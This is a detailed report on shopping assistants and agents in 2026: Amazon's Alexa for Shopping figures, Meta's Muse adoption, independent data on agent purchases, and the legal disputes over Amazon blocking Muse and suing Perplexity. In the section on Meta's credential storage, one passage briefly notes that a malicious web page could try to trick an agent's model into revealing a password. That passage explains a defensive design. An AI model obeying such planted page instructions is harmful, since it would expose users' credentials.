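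Suppose that in a test, customers with access to the assistant spend an average of $1,010 a year, those without it spend $1,000, and a quarter of those with access use it. The extra $10 per customer comes from that quarter, so the effect is $40 per user. Users' orders could still be 50% larger than non-users' orders in the same store. The test would also have to run for months, because if it ended in May, a vacuum cleaner bought that month instead of in June would count as an extra sale.

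Fang, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report experiments of this kind at a large cross-border online retailer in *Generative AI and Firm Productivity*. Over six months in 2023 and 2024, they tested generative AI in seven parts of the retailer's business, with millions of shoppers and products. The effect on sales ranged from zero to 16.3%, with the largest gain coming from a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought. Four of the seven uses had positive effects, together worth about $5 per shopper a year.

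The gains came mainly from a larger share of shoppers making a purchase. This supports the idea behind Amazon's 60% figure, that answering questions helps people complete a purchase, but gives little support to the idea that an assistant makes each order much larger. Even the best result was far below 60%, as one would expect if much of Amazon's gap comes from selection, though the two companies differ too much for the comparison to prove this.

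Some of the differences suggest a smaller effect at Amazon. In the experiments, the gains depended on how much the AI added to what the retailer already offered, and Amazon's product pages already had reviews and answers to shoppers' questions before Rufus existed. Less experienced shoppers also benefited more, and many of Amazon's American customers have used the store for years. On the other hand, the experiments used AI models from 2023 and 2024, and today's are far more capable. Amazon's estimate of about $40 is per user, whereas the experiments' $5 is an average over all shoppers, including those who never used the AI features. If one shopper in eight had used them, the gain in the experiments would also be about $40 per user.

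## How many people use Muse and other rival agents

Herrera compared Amazon's 400 million users with Meta's figure for Muse, the agent Amazon blocked. Meta's figure was more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada who had set up Muse by 21 October. Amazon's number is about 40 times as large, but that ratio is not a reliable measure of relative popularity, because Muse was only six weeks old, it does much besides shopping, and Meta counts its users by a different rule.

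### How Muse shops for its user

Meta released Muse on 8 September 2026. Its launch post, *Introducing Muse* (2026), calls Muse an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". Muse was first available to iOS and Android users in the United States, according to Android Authority's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026). People message Muse in a chat that looks like a text-message thread. Axios' launch-day article, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), reports that they can name their agent, give it an avatar and choose how it communicates.

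Each Muse agent runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud that is separate from the user's phone. Muse can therefore use a website much as a person with a laptop would. If someone asks it for wireless headphones under $150, it opens a store's site, looks through the products, puts a pair in the cart, fills in the delivery and payment forms and pays. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a page of data from a company that screens online orders for fraud, describes the same routine for Grok, ChatGPT Agent and an agent called Instinct. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the payment company Stripe has handled purchases for Muse from the start.

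The ordinary version of ChatGPT and Google's agent instead buy through a commerce protocol, a shared set of technical rules that lets an agent use a store's checkout. They can buy only from stores that support their protocol. Muse can try to buy from any store with a website, but the store may block it because its visits resemble the automated traffic that anti-bot software tries to stop. Not needing a protocol helps explain how Muse's users could shop widely in the first weeks without waiting for each retailer to build a connection. Amazon was also free to block Muse, and did so 12 days after the agent's release.

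Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, told analysts in October that the company was developing a standard called the Personal Agent Protocol with partners including Shopify and Walmart. The standard would let a shopper's agent deal directly with a retailer's agent instead of, in Li's words, "attempting to navigate every digital experience like a human".

### Which retailers welcome it

Besides Walmart and Best Buy, Muse's partners include Shopify, according to Herrera. Shopify supplies the software that merchants use to run their online shops, so its support could give Muse access to many independent stores.

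AiSeek's *Walmart opens Black Friday shopping through Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026), a digest of other outlets' reporting, says that Walmart launched its Agent Gateway, which connects outside assistants to its online store, in October and brought its Black Friday offers into Muse in November. Muse users can search Walmart's products, compare them and look for deals, but the agent does not see their past Walmart purchases. Jassy's objection that horizontal agents lack a customer's shopping history therefore holds even at a retailer that works with Muse. Muse may be able to recover some of that history from email, since many users connect it to their inboxes, which often contain years of order confirmations.

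Other retailers are holding back. *Meta's Muse Won Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) reports that eBay has closed its store to outside agents. Li said adoption "will likely be uneven" because some businesses don't want to give up their relationship with customers. Cost may be another reason. Meta plans to keep Muse free for most people and charge businesses a fee on the sales it helps complete, so stores that let Muse in now can expect to pay later. The plan also gives Meta a commercial reason to publicize how much its users shop, just as Amazon has a commercial reason to publicize the use of its own assistant.

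### The top of Apple's chart

Revell (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse becomes App Store's hottest download* that Muse was the top free app in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT, two weeks after its release. A month later, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said it had been first "almost every day". It was still the most downloaded free app in the United States on 29 November, according to Faisal.

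An app's place on the chart mostly reflects recent downloads. People who already have ChatGPT on their phones don't download it again, so a new app can rank above it with a small fraction as many users.

Meta also advertised Muse heavily. From 14 to 27 September, Muse received half of the daily exposure from Meta's advertisements for its own products, according to 赵 in *推出22天下载突破500万！Muse“火爆”超过当年ChatGPT*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The article uses estimates from Sensor Tower, which tracks apps. Few companies could match this campaign, because 3.64 billion people use Meta's apps every day.

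By the same estimates, Muse reached 5 million downloads in 22 days, while ChatGPT took 56 days, Grok 103 and Claude 492. Muse's time is a record for an AI app, but ChatGPT launched when the public hardly knew what an AI chatbot was, and neither ChatGPT nor Claude had a social network to promote it. Threads, Disney+ and Pokémon Go all grew faster than Muse. Hutchinson (2026) writes in *Meta's Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* that 23 apps have reported this level of uptake.

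### What Meta counted in October

The figure of 10 million comes from Zuckerberg's opening remarks to analysts on 21 October, 43 days after the launch. He said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada "have set up Muse personal agents" (transcript of Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, 2026). The count presumably includes people who tried their agent once and never came back.

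In that respect the count resembles Amazon's, which includes a customer for 12 months after a single question. But starting to use Muse takes more effort. Amazon's customers can ask its assistant something within seconds in an app they already have, while Muse users have to get a new product and create an agent, and they often connect an email account or calendar. People in Meta's count have therefore probably shown more interest, on average, than people in Amazon's.

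Zuckerberg also said that about 25% of the people who have set up Muse use it "on any given day", or roughly 2.5 million people. Amazon has not given a rate of use for its 400 million. Osmonbekov restates Zuckerberg's figure as a quarter of users using Muse daily, which is a stronger claim. If half of users opened Muse every other day and the other half never did, 25% would use it on an average day, but nobody would use it daily.

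The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports internal Meta data from around 1 October. More than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, and more than 4 million, about a third more, used it "in some way". The gap may arise because Muse can send a suggestion or the result of a long task without a new request, and someone who opens that message has used Muse without typing anything. Amazon similarly has to decide whether to count customers who look at a price chart but never chat.

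### From 10 million users to 2.5 million shoppers

Zuckerberg called shopping the most common use of Muse. He said "more than a quarter of people who are using Muse" shop with it, with an average purchase of over $200. If he meant a quarter of everyone who had set up an agent, Muse had at least 2.5 million shoppers in the United States and Canada after six weeks.

Zuckerberg may have meant a quarter of a smaller group. Faisal takes it to be a quarter of weekly users, who numbered just over 4 million at the start of October. That would make about 1 million shoppers, and somewhat more by the time Zuckerberg spoke. One to three million shoppers is a reasonable range.

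Zuckerberg did not define shopping either. It could include asking Muse to compare strollers and then buying one in a shop, or asking it to look for a better price on something already in a cart. CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* cites retail experts who see this kind of shopping as a "natural evolution from search", and many product searches end without a purchase. Flights and restaurant meals may also count; Forter includes both in its data on what agents buy.

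Muse's users did buy things. Zuckerberg said that in the first week Meta had to work with Stripe to raise credit limits, because volumes were higher than either company expected. But payment data suggest that far fewer than 2.5 million people had bought something by 21 October. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Stripe recorded $20 million of orders placed by AI agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, or $5 million a day for all agents together at the busiest time of the year. At that rate, orders over Muse's first 43 days would have totalled $215 million, enough for about a million purchases of $200. Some users may pay in ways that Stripe's figure misses, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many of Muse's "shoppers" browsed without buying.

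The average of more than $200 is also easy to misread. It covers only completed purchases, however few people made them, and a small number of expensive ones can raise it a lot. In Forter's data for all agents from September to November, the average order was $237, yet 72% of orders were under $200, and 26% were under $50. One order in ten cost more than $500. Travel orders averaged $509 and food deliveries $119. If Muse's orders follow a similar pattern, a typical one costs well under $200.

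Forter puts the average for Muse alone at $229, which is consistent with Meta's figure. Neither number can be compared with Amazon's statement that users of its assistant spend 50% more per order, because Amazon published no dollar amount.

### Downloads since October

The newest figures for Muse are for downloads rather than agents set up. Faisal reports that Muse has passed 20 million downloads, citing J.P. Morgan numbers that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, shared on 29 November. The first 10 million took nearly 40 days and the next 10 million about 28, so Muse reached 20 million around 15 November.

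Downloads have since sped up. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports in *机构：过去30天Muse全球日均下载量接近翻倍，全球覆盖超7亿用户* (2026) that Sensor Tower estimates about 510,000 downloads a day over the latest 30 days, compared with about 260,000 a day in the first 30. At the newer rate, the 19 days from 15 November to 4 December would add almost 10 million downloads, for a total of about 30 million.

New countries account for the increase. Muse is now available in eight: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Brazil, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and Australia. About 70% of recent downloads come from outside the United States, which leaves some 153,000 a day from within it. In its first month, Muse had 260,000 downloads a day from the United States and Canada combined. Unless Canada supplied at least 107,000 of those, which is unlikely because it has about an eighth as many people as the United States,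 daily US downloads have fallen since the launch. They have therefore almost certainly fallen, even though the worldwide rate has nearly doubled.

That is normal for an app whose most eager users came first, and the number of American users could still be growing. But it means the October shopping figures may not apply to all 30 million downloads. Muse's partnership with Best Buy is little use to someone in Tokyo, and the share of users who shop may be lower in countries where Muse has just arrived.

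The headline of the same Chinese report gives Muse's worldwide coverage as more than 700 million "users", but the figure counts people who could use Muse, most of whom have never opened it. According to the report's text, it is Morgan Stanley's estimate of how many people have internet access in the countries where Muse is available. Comparing it with Amazon's 400 million would wrongly suggest that Muse had overtaken Alexa for Shopping within three months.

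The report's retention figures are more informative. Retention is the share of new users still using an app a set number of days after getting it.

| Days after the first use | Muse, 20 September | Muse, 4 December | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 51% | No figure |
| 7 | 30% | 45% | 43% |
| 14 | 23% | 37% | 38% |

By early December, new users were about as likely to stay with Muse for two weeks as with Facebook. This is some evidence that people aren't just trying Muse once because of the advertising. Muse now has roughly 7.5 million daily users if 25% of 30 million use it on a given day, as Zuckerberg's October rate implies, or 11 million if 37% do. The higher number is probably too high, because retention tends to keep falling after two weeks and the earliest users left faster.

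### ChatGPT, Grok and Google

From 23 to 29 November, Muse placed 53% of the orders from outside agents on Forter's network of merchants, Grok 19%, ChatGPT 18%, Instinct 6% and Google 2%. ChatGPT Agent, which works through a store's pages as Muse does, placed another 2%, bringing OpenAI's total to about 20%.

Forter counts an order only if the agent did everything from finding the product to paying for it. Someone who asks ChatGPT which headphones suit long flights, follows a link to a store and pays there is not counted in these shares. Many people use ChatGPT for this sort of advice. The 53% therefore means that Muse completes more purchases by itself than ChatGPT does, at least in the stores that Forter can see, but not that more people shop with Muse.

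Muse's rise does not seem to have come at ChatGPT's expense. Agents that use a commerce protocol (ChatGPT and Google) placed 85% of agent orders in the week of 7 September and 20% in the last week of November. But the total number of agent orders grew sixteenfold over roughly the same period, which implies that orders through ChatGPT and Google more than tripled.

These percentages depend on which merchants use Forter. ChatGPT's share will be lower than in online retail as a whole if few of them support OpenAI's protocol, and the shares of Muse and Grok will be lower if many of them block automated browsers. Forter doesn't publish the number of orders, so we can't convert the shares into a number of people.

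OpenAI also has a closer equivalent of Muse. At the end of September it released Dots, an agent platform with its own customizable cartoon avatars. According to 赵, Dots was at first mainly for businesses, and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company would open it to consumers later. Dots is therefore unlikely to have had much effect on shopping in its first weeks.

### The counts side by side

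| Assistant | Count | What it measures | Period | Countries | One shop or many | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa for Shopping | Over 400 million customers | Used the assistant at least once | 12 months to September or October 2026 | Several, with no breakdown | Mainly one | Amazon |
| Muse | Over 10 million people | Set up an agent, for any purpose | 8 September to 21 October 2026 | US and Canada | Many | Meta |
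| Muse | Over a quarter of the people using it | Shopped, with or without buying | Not stated, within the same six weeks | US and Canada | Many | Meta |
| Muse | Over 3 million people | Gave the agent a prompt, for any purpose | A week, around 1 October 2026 | US and Canada | Many | The Information |
| Muse | 53% of agent orders | Agent placed the order | 23 to 29 November 2026 | Forter's global network | Many | Forter |
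| ChatGPT, including ChatGPT Agent | 20% of agent orders | Agent placed the order | 23 to 29 November 2026 | Forter's global network | Many | Forter |
| Grok | 19% of agent orders | Agent placed the order | 23 to 29 November 2026 | Forter's global network | Many | Forter |
| Google | 2% of agent orders | Agent placed the order | 23 to 29 November 2026 | Forter's global network | Many | Forter |

### Why 400 million against 10 million is not a ratio of popularity

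The ratio of 40 to 1 is too high as a measure of how much people like each product, because Amazon's count had a year to grow and Muse's had six weeks. Amazon's count also covers every country where its assistant is available, compared with two countries for Muse. Meta had to persuade people to try something new, while Amazon put its assistant in the search bar of an app its customers already used.

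Everyone in Amazon's count used a shopping assistant, but many of the people in Meta's set up Muse to handle their email or calendar. Counting only Muse's 2.5 million likely shoppers raises the ratio of Amazon's users to Muse's from 40 to 160. Restricting Amazon's count to the same six weeks and two countries as Meta's would lower the ratio, but nobody outside Amazon knows by how much.

A ratio also obscures the overlap between the two groups, since many people must use both products. Since 20 September, Muse users who want something from Amazon have had to shop there themselves, and they may well consult Alexa for Shopping when they do. Anyone who does is included in both Amazon's 400 million users and Meta's 10 million.

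Alexa for Shopping almost certainly had more shoppers than Muse in the autumn, unless a large part of Amazon's count comes from people who only glanced at a price chart or an AI overview. The size of the lead is much less certain. Amazon's annual total implies an average of at least 33 million users a month, while Muse had perhaps 3 million shoppers by 21 October. The two would be level in the United States and Canada only if less than a tenth of Amazon's users were in those countries, which is very unlikely because Amazon offers the fullest version of the assistant to American customers.

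Amazon's lead is less certain if the comparison covers only purchases that software completes. Amazon's count would then include only people who bought something through Auto Buy or Buy for Me, and the 400 million figure doesn't show how many did. Muse might be ahead by that measure, since completing purchases is one of its main functions.

A direct comparison would need to count the same action in the same country over the same month, such as how many Americans asked each assistant about a product in October and how many had it place an order. A survey could get close by asking one group of people about both products, which would also show how many use both.

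Some narrower comparisons are already fair. Forter's shares for Muse, Grok and ChatGPT cover the same week, merchants and action, though they count only completed orders.

Threads, the social network Meta launched in 2023, is probably the best benchmark for Muse, because Meta could promote both through the same apps. Threads gained downloads faster, but Zuckerberg said early use of Muse was more than twice the level at which Threads started. Muse therefore seems to have attracted fewer people at first and kept more of them.

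## What independent data show about buying through AI

Amazon and Meta each count their own users and benefit from a high number. Surveys, web analytics and payment records offer an outside check, although several of the firms that publish them also sell AI shopping services. In the 2026 holiday season, about half of American shoppers planned to use AI in some way, but AI agents probably accounted for less than 0.1% of Americans' online spending.

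Both can be true because they describe different behaviour. A person might ask ChatGPT about headphones and later buy a pair in a shop, click a link in its answer and pay on the store's website, or have Muse place the order. Surveys are the best source on how people use AI to research products, because often only the shopper knows what led to a purchase. Web analytics can record visits that come from AI services, and payment and fraud-screening companies can count the orders that agents place.

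### Research with AI

The National Retail Federation (NRF), the trade group for American retailers, asked people about their shopping plans before the holiday season. *Half of holiday shoppers plan to use AI this season* (Zeller, 2026) reports that 68% of Generation Z and 63% of millennials intended to use AI. The overall figure was one half, so older shoppers must have been well below that. People wanted help with gift ideas, product research and finding deals, and some wanted help with the final decision.

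Two days later, NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) gave a higher NRF figure, 59%, for the Thanksgiving weekend. The two figures may cover different groups, because people who shop that weekend are probably keener on deals than holiday shoppers in general.

Plans don't reliably predict what people do. The NRF release that NPR cites forecast about 183 million shoppers for the weekend, but NRF's *Record 219.7 Million Consumers Shop Over Thanksgiving Holiday Weekend* (2026) later put the actual number a fifth higher. Plans to use AI could overstate or understate actual use. Some people who meant to ask a chatbot will have gone straight to a store they know, and others will have read an AI-written summary without planning to.

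*Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites a survey finding that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task. This is a low bar, much like Amazon's 12-month count, since a single question about a product is enough. Only 23% trust generative AI to handle transactions for them.

PYMNTS's *Black Friday's Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (2026) found that people who used AI for all or most of their Black Friday purchases expected to spend 46% more than average, and nearly half bought more items than on the previous Black Friday. The 46% gap is close to the 50% that Amazon reported for spending per order, although the survey covers AI from any company and doesn't measure single orders. PYMNTS describes these shoppers as having "brought bigger budgets", which suggests that much of the difference existed before they used AI. This makes it more likely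 that Amazon's gap is also largely a selection effect.

### Arriving at a shop from an AI service

Adobe sells software that retailers use to track visits to their websites. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) draws on more than 1 trillion visits to US retail sites and 100 million products. The $15.6 billion is Adobe's figure for all online spending on Cyber Monday, up 9.5% from a year earlier. Only part of that spending came from people using AI.

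Adobe counts a visit as AI traffic when a person using an AI chat service or browser follows a link to a store. On Cyber Monday this traffic was 91% higher than a year earlier and 1,373% higher than two years earlier. Together, these figures imply that it grew by about 670% in the first of those two years (14.7 ÷ 1.91 ≈ 7.7 times as many visits). AI traffic is still growing far faster than online shopping as a whole, but much more slowly than it was.

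The release doesn't give AI's share of visits, so a 91% increase could be a rise from 1% of visits to nearly 2%, or from 0.1% to nearly 0.2%. Adobe publishes shares of revenue for other channels: 31.5% for paid search, 25.1% for affiliates and partners (including influencers), and 4.5% for social media.

Salesforce, whose software also runs many online stores, found slower growth in US AI traffic, at 67%, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026), a digest published on the morning of Cyber Monday. The two companies track different retailers and their figures cover different days, so the gap between 67% and 91% is not surprising.

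Adobe also compares visits from AI services with visits from other sources, such as email, social media and paid search. The AI visits were ahead on every measure, by a wider margin than in 2025.

| AI visits compared with other visits | Cyber Monday 2025 | Cyber Monday 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent browsing | 36% more | 94% more |
| Pages viewed | 2% more | 47% more |
| Likelihood of leaving immediately | 29% lower | 51% lower |
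| Likelihood of a purchase | 17% higher | 72% higher |
| Revenue per visit | 35% higher | 103% higher |

Most of the additional revenue comes from more visits ending in a purchase, not from larger orders. If 50 of every 1,000 ordinary visits ended in a $100 order, they would bring in $5,000. The same number of AI visits would produce 86 orders and $10,150, or about $118 per order. Orders after an AI visit are therefore about 18% larger, up from 15% in 2025. That difference is well below the 50% gap between users and non-users of Amazon's assistant, even though people who click through from a chatbot are also a self-selected group.

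AI visitors buy more often partly because fewer of them leave immediately. If 40 of every 100 ordinary visitors leave at the first page, Adobe's figures imply that only about 20 of every 100 AI visitors do, which leaves 80 potential buyers instead of 60. Among the people who stay, AI visitors would be 28% more likely to buy, compared with 72% among all visitors. The 40 is an assumption, but any realistic rate would lower the 72% figure somewhat. One would expect fewer early exits from people who follow a link to a product they have just described to a chatbot than from people who tap an advertisement while looking at a friend's photos.

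People who arrive at a store from an AI service look at more pages than other visitors and spend longer on each. This suggests that the chatbot helps them choose where to look, but that they still decide what to buy after they arrive. They may also be looking for more expensive things, which people research for longer however they reach the store.

Adobe's data can't establish its claim that AI "is driving more revenue" for retailers. A customer who would once have found a coffee machine through a search engine may now find it through ChatGPT, so the store gains an AI visit but loses a search visit. There is no sign yet that AI is taking sales from paid search, whose share of revenue rose 5% from the year before. Adobe credits the record spending mainly to discounts and new products.

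Lagonsin (2026), in *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week*, reports that AI shopping agents made four times as many visits to stores on commercetools, a platform for online retailers, as a month earlier. Personal agents accounted for most of these visits. Because the visits were made by software, they can't be added to Adobe's count of clicks by people. An agent comparing the price of one television might open a dozen pages in several stores and buy nothing. The increase also overstates underlying growth, since most shopping traffic rises in the week of Black Friday.

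### Orders placed by agents

At the merchants in Forter's network, agents placed 197 times as many orders from 26 to 30 November as in the 2025 peak season. Muse placed about half of them, so the other agents together still placed roughly 90 times the 2025 total.

Multiples like these mainly reflect how rare agent orders were in 2025. If agents placed one order in a million then, they would place about one in 5,000 now. Forter approved $9.9 billion of orders by people and agents over those days, 19% more than a year earlier, but doesn't publish the agents' share.

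The average order placed through an AI agent was $218 this peak season, compared with $98 for direct purchases, but much of that gap probably comes from what people ask agents to buy, such as flights. The agent average was down from $237 in autumn, which may reflect a shift from travel to ordinary holiday shopping.

Landymore compares Stripe's $20 million in agent orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday with the $40 billion in total payments Stripe processed over the same period in 2025, which puts agents' share of spending at one dollar in 2,000. The true share is probably lower, because Stripe's total has likely grown since then.

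FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026) summarizes further details that Stripe published on 8 December. Spending by agents reached 115 times its 1 September level and an annual rate of more than $1 billion. If both figures describe the same moment, agents were spending only about $24,000 a day through Stripe at the start of September, a week before Meta released Muse.

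| Stripe's agent purchases | Black Friday, against the previous Friday | Cyber Monday, against the previous Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Up 95% | Up 65% |
| Number of purchases | Up 71% | Up 55% |
| Number of users | Up 49% | No figure |

All online shopping jumps on these days, so the increases don't show that agents made a larger share of purchases relative to people. The mix of what agents bought is more informative. Flights, travel and accommodation made up more than 40% of their purchases in early and mid-November. Retail then made up 63% on Black Friday and about half on each of the next three days.

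Retail purchases by agents therefore totaled $10 million to $13 million over the four days. Adobe's figures for American online spending on the same days add up to $41.5 billion, so agents accounted for about 0.03%. Stripe's data don't cover every agent's payments, but they would have to leave out more than two-thirds of agents' retail spending for the share to reach 0.1%. If the data include purchases outside the United States, the true share is lower.

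*Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a much looser estimate from Ndidi Oteh, who runs Accenture Song, the marketing arm of the consulting firm Accenture. Oteh thinks agents made less than 1% of American purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday and could make 10% next year. The payment data suggest that the current share is far below 1%. Growing from 0.03% to 10% in a year would be an increase of more than 300 times, faster than the rise at Forter's merchants, which started from almost nothing.

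At an average of $218 per order, Stripe's $20 million would be about 92,000 orders over a weekend when nearly 220 million Americans went shopping. These numbers support Jassy's remark that few customers use outside agents yet. According to Wahba, 23% of adults trust AI with a transaction. They far outnumber the people who bought something this way, so lack of trust can't be the whole explanation. Some of those adults can't use an agent in the store they prefer, as with Muse at Amazon. Others may enjoy shopping, which a marketing director quoted by Landymore called "not really a problem to be solved".

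Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, called the technology "three-month-old" and said that customers seemed to be coming back. FinWave Japan reported that 41% of the people who bought through an agent over the weekend were doing so for the first time, so 59% had done it before.

### What the data can show about Alexa for Shopping

Most of these datasets would miss Amazon's assistant, whether or not they cover Amazon's store.

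| Data | What they count | Do they cover Amazon's store? | Would they register Alexa for Shopping? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys reported by Zeller, NPR and Wahba | People who plan to use AI, or have used it | Yes, since people can have any shop in mind | Only if people think of it as AI, and not separately |
| Adobe | Clicks from AI services to US retail sites | Adobe doesn't name the sites | Not when customers use it inside Amazon's store |
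| Lagonsin, on commercetools | Visits by agents | Almost certainly not | No |
| Forter | Orders that agents completed | Forter doesn't name its merchants | It is not among the agents listed |
| Stripe, as reported by Landymore and FinWave Japan | Value of purchases through agents | Not stated | Probably not |

If someone opens Amazon's app and asks the assistant ten questions about headphones, Adobe would record no AI traffic, because the person did not click a link from an AI service. If Amazon is in Adobe's sample, that visit would count among the non-AI visits that Adobe compares with AI visits. A person who follows a link from ChatGPT to Amazon would count as AI traffic even if they had never used Amazon's assistant. The 91% increase therefore neither supports nor contradicts Amazon's 400 million figure.

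Alexa for Shopping could appear in Forter's data through Buy for Me purchases at other merchants. But six other agents account for all of Forter's agent orders after rounding. Either Buy for Me places very few orders with Forter's merchants, or Forter doesn't classify them as agent orders. Auto Buy purchases happen in Amazon's own store, so outsiders would find them even harder to identify.

The surveys allow a rough check on the 400 million. The United States has about 270 million adults, so if Wahba's 54% refers to Americans, roughly 145 million of them have knowingly used AI for shopping, with any company's product. At least 250 million of Amazon's users must therefore be outside the United States, under 18, duplicate accounts, or people who wouldn't describe what they did as using AI. If half of the 400 million were American adults, at least 55 million of those would have used the assistant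 without regarding it as AI, perhaps by looking at a price chart or typing a question into the search bar. The survey may undercount, but it suggests that Amazon's total is mostly foreign, includes many people who barely used the assistant, or both.

None of these sources gives the share of Amazon visits or purchases that involve the assistant. A research firm could estimate that share from a panel of people who let software record their browsing, but the firm would have to decide whether an AI overview in the search results counts as involving the assistant. Amazon's figure of 400 million doesn't cover the holidays, because Amazon announced it four weeks before Black Friday.

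At the holiday weekend's pace of $5 million a day, agents' purchases through Stripe would total $1.8 billion a year. Amazon's February estimate for Rufus was nearly $12 billion a year, counting only incremental sales, while Stripe's figure includes everything agents bought. Most of Amazon's amount presumably came from orders that customers placed themselves. If Amazon's estimate is even roughly right, helping people choose is still a much bigger business than buying for them.

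## Why Amazon blocked Muse, and what the courts have said

Amazon blocked Muse 12 days after Meta released it, when agents were placing very few orders in any store. Before the block, Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta declined. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) mentions one request, while *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (MediaPost, 2026) mentions several. According to Amazon, Meta never said that Muse would use the store, so this exchange probably happened within those 12 days.

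Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of Sunday, 20 September. People who sent Muse to Amazon's store saw a pop-up that read "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". In the same pop-up, Amazon reminded customers that they had agreed to those conditions, although it was Meta that had turned down the request.

Lara Hendrickson, an Amazon spokesperson, said apps offering to buy from other businesses should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part. She compared Muse to food delivery apps and online travel agencies.

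The comparison is only partly convincing. A delivery app is a business with its own list of restaurants and fees, whereas Muse can sign in as the customer and use the store's ordinary pages, more like a personal assistant who knows the customer's password. Much of the dispute, in public and in court, is about whether an agent is more like the delivery app or the assistant.

### Amazon's objections and Meta's answers

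Amazon has made five specific complaints about Muse. When the block began, Meta had directly addressed only one of them, in advance, in its launch post. Constantin reports that Meta did not respond to questions from Bloomberg, Business Insider or GeekWire.

Amazon complains that Meta sent an agent into its store without notice. Meta's launch post announced that Muse could shop "across the internet" but did not name Amazon.

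Amazon also objects that Muse does not identify itself while browsing. Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) require every agent to give its name in the user agent string, a short line of text that a browser or other program sends with each page request. They define an agent broadly, as software that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone. ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, a record kept by a service that tracks companies' terms, shows that this rule was in force on 11 August 2026, four weeks before Muse appeared.

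Even if Muse had identified itself, Amazon could still have excluded it, because the same conditions bar any agent that Amazon has asked to stay away. Requiring agents to identify themselves lets Amazon tell them from people and then decide which ones to admit.

The third complaint is that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". It keeps any login details a user shares in secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. For payment, Stripe's Link service can generate a single-use card number, so the store never gets the real one.

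TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) finds that the two companies' statements partly contradict each other, but both can be true. Amazon complains that Meta stores customers' Amazon passwords, and Meta's description confirms that it does. Meta denies only that the AI model can read them. Keeping passwords from the model protects customers, because a malicious web page cannot trick the model into revealing a password it cannot access. It does not help customers who don't want Meta to store their Amazon passwords at all.

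Meta also planned to introduce Muse Confidential VM later in 2026, a version that encrypts everything on the user's virtual machine with a key only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it". This implies that Meta could technically access data in the version Amazon blocked.

Amazon's fourth complaint is that Muse scrapes account data, copying information such as past orders from the customer's account pages. The Conditions of Use forbid copying account information "for the benefit of any third party". Meta has not replied to this complaint, but it says it does not share the data on a user's virtual machine with its advertising systems. It does use people's interactions with Muse to train its AI models unless they opt out. Whether Meta benefits from what Muse reads on Amazon may therefore depend on whether the user has opted out, and many users never change that setting.

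Muse can't avoid reading some account pages. If a customer asks it to reorder the same coffee filters, it has to look at previous orders. The customer would probably see that as part of the task, but Amazon could see it as a competitor collecting a purchase history that Amazon spent years building.

Amazon also told Business Insider that agents bypass its personalized shopping pages and show people products that don't fit their history. Meta has not answered this complaint either, though it promotes Muse's own memory of what matters to the user. If Muse signs in to the customer's account, Amazon can still personalize the pages it sends. Any loss of personalization would then come from Muse choosing products by its own criteria, which some customers may want.

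### How the case against Perplexity began

Amazon's dispute with Meta began when Amazon blocked Muse. The best available guide to the law on shopping agents is the rulings in Amazon's court case with Perplexity, an AI company that makes a search service and a web browser called Comet.

According to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025), Amazon first asked Perplexity to stop using agents to shop in its store around late 2024. Perplexity agreed, then started again in 2025. Amazon sent a formal demand to stop, which Perplexity called "bullying". Amazon sued in November 2025.

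Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal law makes it illegal to access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. A company can sue over this if its losses reach $5,000 within a year. Amazon met that threshold partly by counting the hours its employees spent on tools to detect and block Comet.

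On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California granted a preliminary injunction, which applies until a court decides the case. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) describes it as an order for Perplexity to stop using Comet for purchases in Amazon's store. Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". In her view, Perplexity needed Amazon's consent as well as the customer's.

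Chesney had described the matter as a close call in a tentative ruling. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the lawyer Kieran McCarthy repeats his earlier criticism that her decision was "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to AI agents.

The injunction never took effect. Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the court paused the order on 17 March, the day it was due to begin.

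### Who "accesses" the store

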